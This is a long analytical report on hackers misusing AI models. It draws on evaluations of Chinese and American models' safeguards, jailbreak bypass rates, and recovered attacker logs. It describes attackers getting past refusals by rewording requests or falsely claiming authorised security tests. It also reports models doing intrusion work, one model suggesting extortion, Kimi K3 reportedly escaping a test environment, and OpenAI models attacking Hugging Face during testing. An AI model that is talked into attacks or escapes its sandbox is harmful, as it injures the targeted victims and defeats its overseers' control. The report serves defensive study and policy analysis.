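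They do help explain why Li, TeamT5's analyst, could describe DeepSeek's guardrails as very low even though the model refuses plain requests. A hacker needs to find only one working bypass and can then reuse it, unless the host blocks it or closes the account.

CAISI's later tests of other Chinese models point to another weakness. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or developing an exploit. It gave each model the requests unaltered, then with whichever of 30 public bypasses worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, but it refused none of ten further tasks that involved building working exploits without any stated malicious purpose.

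The exploit tasks are closer to what TeamT5 says Grimfengxi did with DeepSeek. Hackers don't need to state a criminal purpose, so a model trained to refuse openly criminal requests can still do much of the work they find useful.

CAISI thought GLM-5.2's safeguards were potentially harder to bypass than those of the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The safeguard tests also included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, and tested the American models with their public filters on. It warned that DeepSeek's API might give different results, and noted that people who hold the weights can remove refusals, so the tests show the least help a determined user could get.

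In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' filters, so these scores measure hacking ability rather than willingness to help.

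| Test | Model | How the testers ran it | Response to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 (NIST) | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Downloaded weights | Responded to 94% with a bypass |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's API | Refused all plain requests; bypasses worked 98–100% of the time |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Refused most malicious requests but none of ten exploit tasks |
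| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Presumably hosted, as the weights were not yet public | Safeguards did not prevent exploit work |

None of these results covers V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4-Pro on the API. As of December 2026, NIST listed no evaluation of a DeepSeek model newer than V4-Pro.

### Is the US government a fair judge?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones. When the department released the September 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He called the work a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI was more careful and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

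The choice of comparison can also favour one side. In the July 2026 tests, the American models had their filters and the Chinese ones did not. This is a reasonable way to compare a public American service with a private copy of a Chinese model, but it can't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably or which hosted service is safer.

Still, the main finding about bypasses doesn't depend on CAISI. DeepSeek's own paper reported an 85.9% failure rate for R1 without the filter, not far from the 94% that CAISI measured for a later version with different questions. Struppek and colleagues found much the same on V4-Pro. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, such as its May 2026 finding that V4-Pro was more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. There is little sign that Lutnick's department invented the weakness, though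 it clearly used CAISI's results to promote American products.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures forbid content that threatens national security or undermines the state, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

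The measures cover illegal use as well as illegal content. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law must respond, for example by warning the user, limiting the account or ending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. DeepSeek's terms list almost the same steps. But the duty starts when the provider discovers the activity, so a company may rarely have to act if it seldom looks for hackers. The measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public.

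Reporting hackers to the authorities may be of little use when the hackers work for the state. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that DeepSeek stores user data in China and that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. Those agencies could obtain DeepSeek's records of an attack on Taiwan, while the victims might never hear of it. An ordinary criminal who attacked Chinese organisations, as the Zhuhai hacker did, would have more to fear from being reported.

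### Could DeepSeek use its political filters to catch hackers?

DeepSeek's models avoid or slant answers on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Some of this comes from the weights themselves. In the September 2025 tests, which used downloaded copies, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In December 2025, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It also found that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

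Political training of this kind shows that a developer can influence what a model says, but not that the company monitors its users. The filter in the R1 paper is better evidence of monitoring, because it runs on DeepSeek's servers and checks for political and criminal content together. One of its eleven standards requires replies to comply with "local policies", another covers hacking, and a third forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions, which could apply to both hackers and ordinary users trying to avoid censorship. The filter gives DeepSeek the means to screen individual exchanges for hacking.

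Screening for hacking is harder to do well than screening for politics. The name of a banned movement is a fairly reliable sign of a sensitive conversation, but programmers use words such as "exploit" and "password" in ordinary work. Including these words in a keyword list would send many harmless conversations for review, but omitting them would miss attacks. The filter also checks only one round at a time, while Anthropic's analysis covers the whole account.

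Retracting a reply is also less useful when the user is running an agent. A website can remove text from the screen, but an agent framework may already have carried out the model's command when the retraction arrives. To stop an attack in progress, DeepSeek would need to block replies before sending them or suspend the account.

### The case for open models

DeepSeek acknowledges in the R1 paper that sharing models openly spreads useful technology but also creates a risk of misuse. It proposes that whoever hosts a model add safeguards.

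Some defenders of Chinese open models argue that closed ones are no better. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Wei (2026) argued in a South China Morning Post opinion column, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, that closed models "aren't inherently safer" and called for countries to cooperate on AI risks. The incident does show that a company can keep its weights private and still lose control of what its models do. But it happened during OpenAI's own testing, so it is weak evidence of how well a provider can stop customers from hacking.

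The Chinese government may be reconsidering how open it wants AI models to be. In July 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw China weighing the security risks of these models against their value to its technology industry. Some policy analysts warned that new regulation could be close.

Z.ai has already become more cautious. In August it said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a delay gives the developer a last chance to fix weaknesses before anyone downloads the model. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash the following month without a similar delay.

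## Did stricter controls on Western models hold the hackers back?

Stricter controls slowed some hackers down but did not keep determined ones out. OpenAI refused requests from an account it believes is linked to the Zhuhai hacker, then disabled the account. At least one Chinese state-linked group, Slime22, got Claude to help by lying about its purpose, and recovered logs show criminals doing the same with few interruptions. DeepSeek's weak controls probably attracted hackers by saving them effort, though its low price and easy availability in China may have mattered as much.

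### Refusals that got in the way

Bloomberg's story about TeamT5 doesn't quantify the extra effort that Charles Li says hackers need to get past Western guardrails. That effort could be a few minutes of rewording prompts or weeks of opening new accounts.

OpenAI took more concrete action against the Zhuhai hacker. It told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. When the attempts continued, its safety systems flagged and disabled an account the company believed was part of the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI.

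Unit 42 thinks controls like these "likely" led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, the most permissive option. That is plausible, but OpenAI's requests and dates are not public, so the hacker may already have been using DeepSeek. The hacker also maintained a program that collected news of software flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. If DeepSeek was already working in that program, the hacker might have used it in the next tool out of convenience.

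The clearest case of a refusal sending a hacker to another model comes from Cisco Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco. In August 2026 it published a study of prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed. One Spanish-speaking hacker asked a model to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, and the hacker spent a lot of time arguing with it before switching to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. The hacker's agent then copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

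Talos does not name either model, so the case is not direct evidence about DeepSeek. It supports Li's general point that refusals slow hackers down, but it also shows that the delay may do little to protect victims if a more compliant model is available.

Refusals can also come too late. Another person in the Talos study asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built it, and objected only when later requests suggested that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Its continued objections made the tool harder to improve, but the person already had a basic version.

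### A comparison that Unit 42 never made

Some coverage of the Zhuhai case says that a hacker gave the same job to several models and only DeepSeek agreed. Enterprise DNA's *DeepSeek Used in Autonomous Cyberattack After Claude Refused* says that Claude and OpenAI's controls "blocked the same attempts". Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) says that the hacker tried Claude Code and Codex first and both refused.

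Unit 42 does not describe the hackers testing the controls on Western models. The Claude Code history it recovered has ten entries from three sessions. They are checks on which model was selected, connection tests and one request to install a software package. None is a request for help with hacking, so there is no record of Claude refusing anything.

Unit 42 did not recover any Codex conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had refused some requests, but nobody outside the company knows whether those requests resembled the work DeepSeek did on 7 May. Unit 42 also does not say which tool the hacker tried first. It may have encouraged the mistake by writing that the hacker "attempted to use Western models" and that provider-side controls probably limited their usefulness.

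Codex may have helped with the attacks that worked. The hacker had marked folders of exploit code as trusted in Codex's settings, which let it read, change and run the files. Unit 42 could not verify that the hacker used Codex on those files, but called the overlap between the folders and the successful campaigns "notable". The manual attacks did all the confirmed damage, so if Codex wrote some of the code for them, the model with stricter controls contributed more to the harm than the permissive one.

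A real comparison would give each model the same tasks several times, in the same words and through the same agent framework. The government tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models come closer to this than anything in the Zhuhai files.

### Chinese hackers who used American models anyway

TeamT5's study includes a group that got past Anthropic's controls. Slime22 had already broken into a Taiwanese technology company when it turned to Claude Code, according to NDTV. The group set up its own copy of Kali, a standard collection of security-testing tools, and asked Claude to use it to move from one machine to others. The hackers posed as an engineer carrying out security tests. Anthropic did not answer Bloomberg's questions, so it is unclear whether Anthropic noticed.

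The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes a very similar intrusion at an organisation in Thailand. The attackers, whom TrendAI tentatively links to the group Earth Lamia, also told Claude Code they were running a legitimate test. Claude then scanned the internal network, tried several exploits and collected passwords. Both intrusions, like the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, depended on lies about who was asking and why. A model usually can't check such claims, however well its developer has trained it to refuse.

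In a case involving ChatGPT, the security firm CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots, some as recent as February 2026, from a start-up of about ten people that made hacking tools. The start-up charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software and had at least four hacking groups as customers. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

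The hackers attacked a Western think tank and obtained a database of an employee's messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They consulted ChatGPT while building software to decrypt it. Someone trying to recover their own messages might ask many of the same questions, so there may have been little reason for ChatGPT to refuse. The screenshots show that a company with a commercial product and paying customers used an American model for a difficult technical problem, even though DeepSeek was easy to get in China.

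CrowdStrike's findings are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that hackers simply choose the models with the weakest controls. The company examined the AI systems of four hacking groups active between May and August 2026, as WIRED reported and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got round the models' safeguards, often by claiming they had permission to test the systems they were attacking.

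The group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. The Chinese-speaking group was one of the two with the most sophisticated software around their models. CrowdStrike could find all this without a provider's help because all four groups had left their systems open to the web. The groups that could use both models seem to have thought Claude was worth the extra trouble. If weak controls had outweighed everything else, they would presumably have relied mainly on DeepSeek.

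### Ten blocks in a thousand sessions

OpenAnalysis, a security research group also known as OALABS, recovered the best record of how often controls interrupt a working hacker. A friend of the group discovered that someone had broken into a server and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the intruder's working folder, which contained Claude Code, Codex and the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The logs record breaches of at least 14 companies.

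The attacker was probably a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The researchers identified him partly because he had asked Claude to edit his CV. He has no known connection to China or any government, and he seems to have had far less skill than a typical state-linked group. He often gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out what to do.

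OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports nine policy violations (log entries that record a blocked request) for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2-Codex across all the sessions, which is less than one block per hundred sessions. The attacker usually got past a block by rewording the request and repeating that he was doing an authorised test.

These figures don't show that Claude was stricter than Codex, because Claude did nearly all the hacking and had many more chances to block something. They also miss some refusals. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* says Codex refused several requests, including ones to scan live targets without authorisation and to display an API key, although the logs contain only one Codex violation. The count presumably covers formal blocks but not replies in which the model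 declined.

The blocks also came late in the attacks, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. Both models often identified this as a request that an honest security tester would have no reason to make. He eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, including extortion and selling access to the victims' systems. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

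Account checks did not help much either, because the attacker was using someone else's Claude account. He broke into a web developer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the Claude installation to a server he controlled. For a time, he and the developer were both using the account. Anthropic would presumably have seen a genuine customer whose work had changed from building websites to attacking companies. That change was a clue, but closing the account would have punished the developer, who was one of the victims.

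OALABS points out that these models were at least a generation old, and that newer ones have stricter filters. The Ethiopian case is therefore a fair test of the controls on the models he used, but weak evidence about those on the newest models.

The same controls also hindered the people investigating him. OALABS triggered several policy violations while using Claude to build a program to sort the logs. Its editor argues against adding more refusals, partly because people, like models, can't always tell an authorised test from a crime. The researchers also think broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to an older or less restrictive model.

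Talos gives no total number of refusals for its larger collection of logs. The team concluded that guardrails gave little protection on any platform, but its cases vary a lot. One Brazilian operator, who may have been doing some legitimate testing, asked a model to run an exploit against a live website. The model refused to do so without written authorisation. In other sessions, a short claim to own the site was enough to get help with password attacks, including one that tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

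The logs also include two long sessions in which a Chinese-speaking operator's AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions. The operator described the work as a hacking competition, but the targets were live services, including platforms that stream video from surveillance cameras. The assistant found a way to watch recordings without an account and turned the method into a reusable tool. It later tried to take over a server, but the exploit did not work.

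Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), "I was hoping there would be a little bit more protection." He added that the models are in a difficult position because some people look for vulnerabilities for a living. He advised companies to build their own defences rather than rely on the models' guardrails.

### Weak controls, price or convenience?

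TeamT5's reasons for DeepSeek's popularity with hackers, including its lax barriers and low running cost, all favor DeepSeek, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helps separate some of them because it is more powerful than DeepSeek's models but costs more. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3.

Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), and they became available on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence requires large companies that host models for others to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, but this would not hinder a hacking group that ran its own copy.

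Strict controls can't explain why hackers avoided Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not hinder UK AISI and CAISI when they tested it. A lack of ability can't explain it either. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chose, which the leading models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

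The remaining explanation is TeamT5's, that Kimi K3 is "prohibitively expensive" for hackers to run. The table applies Kimi K3's prices to the same imaginary campaign as before, with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, and again assumes that each chip rents for $4 per hour.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Download size | 865 gigabytes | 1.56 terabytes |
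| Hosted price per million tokens, input / output | $1.32 / $3.96 at peak | $3 / $15 |
| One campaign through an API, nothing cached | $171.60 | $450 |
| Rented chips for 30 days | $23,040 for eight | $46,080 for sixteen |

Kimi K3 costs about 2.6 times as much per campaign through an API. A private copy would not fit on the eight B200 chips that can run V4-Pro, so a group would probably have to rent a second server, at twice the price. These differences would matter to a lone hacker, or to a contractor running agents all day against thousands of targets. But $450 is a small expense for a government spying on a foreign ministry, so calling the hosted version "prohibitively" expensive seems too strong.

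Timing may be a better explanation for the lack of recorded attacks using Kimi K3 in August. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, less than six weeks before Bloomberg published its story about TeamT5, while V4-Pro had been available since April. Hackers would have needed to try Kimi K3, connect it to their tools and use it in an attack, and TeamT5 would then have had to obtain the files. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence of what hackers thought of Kimi K3, and they may have started using it since.

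A later OODA Loop report, *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say*, describes Kimi K3 getting out of a setup that researchers had built to test its hacking skills. An escape during a test isn't evidence that hackers have adopted the model.

Hackers in China probably favor DeepSeek over American models partly because it is easier to access. They can open a DeepSeek account directly, but need a reseller, a relay or a stolen account to use Claude or ChatGPT. Some of the extra effort that Li says Western models take may therefore come from regional blocks and not from the models' refusals. The blocks are also a kind of misuse control, but they would make DeepSeek more popular in China even if it refused as many requests as Claude.

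Regional blocks can't explain why hackers would choose DeepSeek over other Chinese models. The Zhuhai hacker had also set up four of those, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, which were just as easy to reach from Zhuhai, but Unit 42 found only two sessions in the program that used them. Price, performance, weaker refusals or familiarity could each explain the choice of DeepSeek, and the files don't show which did.

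Other groups have chosen different tools. TrendAI reports that Earth Krahang, the China-aligned group that used AI to improve an exploit, had installed Trae on one of its servers. Trae is a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. Hackers seem to choose software much as other programmers do, by trying several products and keeping what works. Weak controls are one advantage among several, and they matter most for tasks that a stricter model would refuse.

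### How much did the models add?

Controls on the best models matter less if AI gives hackers little they didn't already have. In November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign it had disrupted, two security researchers questioned how much AI had helped the attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

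The logs published since then largely resolve Tentler's objection. An inexperienced attacker got Claude to do most of the work of breaching 14 companies, and the researchers could read the requests and replies. In November 2026, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* reported that attackers had used an open-source agent framework called Cairn to breach their targets autonomously.

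Beaumont's point has held up better. Most of the recovered cases involve published flaws, stolen passwords and ordinary scanning tools. AI has mainly changed how fast people can use these methods and how much skill they need. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. If one could, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until it went undetected. Hackers have always rebuilt their tools after being caught, but they used to do it by hand, which gave defenders some time.

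The benefit also depends on who uses the model. Talos found that novices could produce working attack tools but struggled to improve them, while skilled hackers built systems that found many unknown flaws. The Ethiopian attacker is a partial exception, because he achieved a lot with little skill. State-linked groups already have trained staff, so they are probably among those who gain the most from a capable model and are most willing to put up with some refusals to use one.

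Established defences can still work against familiar hacking methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts think established controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents. Ordinary settings such as a required login defeated the Zhuhai hacker's automated session, which gives the experts' view some support.

### Whose misuse becomes public

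Published cases can make closed models look more popular with hackers than they are, because the number of cases depends partly on how actively each company investigates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Threat Intelligence Group search their own records for misuse and write about what they find. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable cases and that they aren't typical. DeepSeek publishes no comparable reports, so an attack that used its models may never become public, even if Anthropic would have reported the same attack had it used Claude.

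This bias doesn't affect the CrowdStrike, OALABS or Talos cases, which came from files that hackers had left on servers, but those cases have gaps too. Talos studied logs from computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so it was likely to find mostly closed models and would miss hackers who used other software or deleted their logs. TeamT5 concentrates on Chinese groups that attack Taiwan and its neighbours, and hackers in China have an obvious reason to use DeepSeek. Only one of CrowdStrike's four groups worked in Chinese. It is quite possible that hackers favour DeepSeek in China and Claude elsewhere.

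Another bias makes controls look weaker than they are. Researchers usually recover logs from people who managed to attack someone, many of whom had already found a way past the refusals. A hacker who gave up after a few refusals, or lost an account before doing any damage, leaves no victim and probably no exposed server. OpenAI's refusals in the Zhuhai case became public only because the hacker's exposed files led Unit 42 to contact the company.

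## What could put misuse controls on open models, and what would it cost?

DeepSeek and other hosts could stop some hackers with methods that American companies already use, if they were willing to pay for staff and filters and to block some innocent customers. Private copies are harder to control. Researchers have not yet shown how to release a model that programs well but can't easily relearn how to hack. The remaining options are to test models before release, delay or withhold the most dangerous ones, and improve the defences of the networks that hackers attack.

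### More monitoring by hosts

DeepSeek could monitor whole accounts on its API and block harmful replies before sending them, while still releasing open weights. These controls might have stopped the Zhuhai hacker's automated session.

DeepSeek may not want to be the only company paying for monitoring if banned hackers move to another host. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release powerful models, suggests that hosts measure how many abusers switch to other services. If most do, monitoring by one company achieves little.

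A government could require every company that hosts powerful models to check its customers, keep logs and act on signs of hacking. Competing hosts in that country would then face similar costs, and a banned hacker would have fewer places to go. But the expense would be harder for small hosts to bear, and hackers could still use a host in a country without such a rule.

Rules for cloud companies could affect some hackers who run models privately. A cloud company may struggle to tell a server running V4-Pro for hacking from one running it for a shop's chatbot, but it could be required to check the identity of anyone who rents an eight-chip server. These checks would be less intrusive than reading prompts and would give investigators a lead after an attack. They would not affect hackers who own their hardware or rent it in a country without the checks. If hackers run a model on a victim's cloud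 account, an identity check would identify only the victim, but an automatic alert about unexplained use of AI chips might expose the hackers.

Investigators would also learn more if companies shared what they know across borders. In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42 had the hacker's files, OpenAI had records of refused requests, and DeepSeek had handled the requests from the automated attack. Investigators could have learned much more from all of this together than any one company could see. But sharing this data could expose innocent customers' conversations, and one company's mistaken ban could spread to the others. Investigators might also hesitate to send evidence about a state-linked group to a company in that group's country, because the hackers could find out what the investigators know.

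### Would a Chinese host act against its own government's hackers?

DeepSeek has some reason to look for hackers even if it ignores foreign victims, because some users of its models attack targets inside China. Providers already have a duty to act on crimes they discover, and Chinese authorities could require them to search for crimes as well.

A filter can detect an attack without identifying the attacker's employer, so it might interrupt state-linked hackers too. Their employers could then ask DeepSeek for an exemption or give them a private copy of the model.

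Foreign customers could press DeepSeek by refusing to buy from hosts that don't report misuse. That might persuade the company to publish figures on misuse by ordinary criminals, but seems unlikely to make it expose its own country's intelligence services. Legal liability might not help much either. Commey argues that weak liability lets developers ignore harm to outsiders, but a Taiwanese victim would probably struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

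*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who favoured international cooperation on AI security. Governments might find it easier to cooperate against criminal gangs than against spies. China could share data on extortion gangs without exposing its own hackers, and the United States would presumably want to protect its intelligence agencies in the same way. Companies that host the models outside China have fewer reasons to protect Chinese state-linked groups, so they are more likely to ban them.

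### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Since nobody can monitor a private copy, some researchers are trying to make the model itself less useful to attackers. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which software had removed suspect documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

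The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtered models' other abilities showed no measurable damage.

A filter can also remove individual tokens and keep the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. With the filter, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine.

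Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The difference grew with model size, from 3 times as much text as filtering alone for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

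Two million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, which a state-linked group could easily collect. The result doesn't directly contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers. But it shows that "20 times harder" can still be easy for a well-funded attacker.

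None of these three experiments covered hacking. Filtering is likely to work less well there because a model needs to learn about security flaws to write safe code, and code that exploits a flaw uses the same languages and tools as ordinary software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computers.

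Agents create a further problem because they can look up information that was filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. In the Zhuhai session, DeepSeek searched for published exploit code, so removing such code from its training data might not have prevented the attempt.

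### Removing a skill after training

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model may not want to retrain it from scratch. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the model's weights to remove selected knowledge or skills. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection came closest to testing the overlap between hacking and programming. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget the programming language Perl without making it worse at two others, Python and Bash.

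When the researchers edited all 36 of the model's layers, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly at first, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. Broader edits often damaged Bash as well. Edits to a single layer were cleaner and met the researchers' limits in all five runs, but the model regained at least half of the lost skill after training on eight examples.

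Perl is only a stand-in for hacking, and larger models may behave differently. But hacking probably overlaps with ordinary programming even more than Perl does with Python, because hackers can use any of these languages. Proud and Fram suggest that disrupting how a model links the steps of an attack may damage the model less than removing each skill, but they have not yet tested this.

*AGT^AO* (2026) describes a method that lowered a model's score on questions about hacking while keeping its general computer-science score at about 50%. The questions tested what the model could say about hacking, not whether it could break into a network. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that researchers can't yet certify that any of them removes knowledge rather than hiding it.

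| Experiment | What the researchers tried to remove | Result | Did it cover hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology, before training | Resisted 300 million tokens of retraining | No |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, before training | Learning slowed 7,000-fold | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, before and during training | Took 2.09 million tokens to undo | No |
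| Proud and Fram | Perl, after training | At least half regained from eight examples | No, but it covered programming |
| *AGT^AO* | Hacking knowledge, after training | Lower score on written questions | Knowledge only |

Developers could instead train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is easier to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release. The developer could then keep the full model for trusted users such as security teams. The technique would suit hacking well if it worked there, but hacking knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming, which could again make the two hard to separate cleanly.

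*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle way between open and closed models, recommends that developers build safeguards into the weights but describes the methods for doing so as early-stage. Even a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining may not stay protected for long. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an attack of that length might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

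### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers can remove safeguards, a developer should test what a model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025, including for hacking, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

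After the extra training, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of cyber risk.

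That result is weak evidence about models released in 2026, because models have become much better at long tasks in general, as Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network showed. A developer would need to repeat the test for each major model, which takes expert staff and a lot of computing power.

Few developers seem to run this kind of retraining test before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations.

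OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models that were already available. Many supporters of open weights argue that only the added risk should count, because withholding a model protects nobody if hackers can download an equally good one. This is a strong argument for releasing a model that is no better at hacking than V4-Pro.

It works less well for a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. Suppose each new model is 5% better at hacking than the best public one. A reviewer who considers only the latest step might approve ten in a row, and the tenth would be 63% better than the original model. Reviewers can avoid this by also limiting a model's total hacking ability, but if other developers ignore the limit, it mainly restricts those who follow it.

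### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer can keep a new model on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for 11 days, and Z.ai planned to do it with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Meanwhile, the developer can watch how people use the model. If it also gives selected defenders early access, they can use the model to find and fix flaws before hackers get a private copy.

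Commey gives a formula for the chance that an early recipient puts protection in place before the public release and before a sophisticated attacker finds an equivalent model:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the delay in years, μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. Commey's example values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 per year, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With these values, a two-week delay would succeed only about 9% of the time, and a one-year delay about 70%. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but they suggest that two weeks is too short for most defenders.

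Never releasing the weights preserves the developer's control, but attackers may still get similar abilities elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. Commey argues that withholding the weights can favour sophisticated attackers, because they may find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders. With the study's example values, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of defenders.

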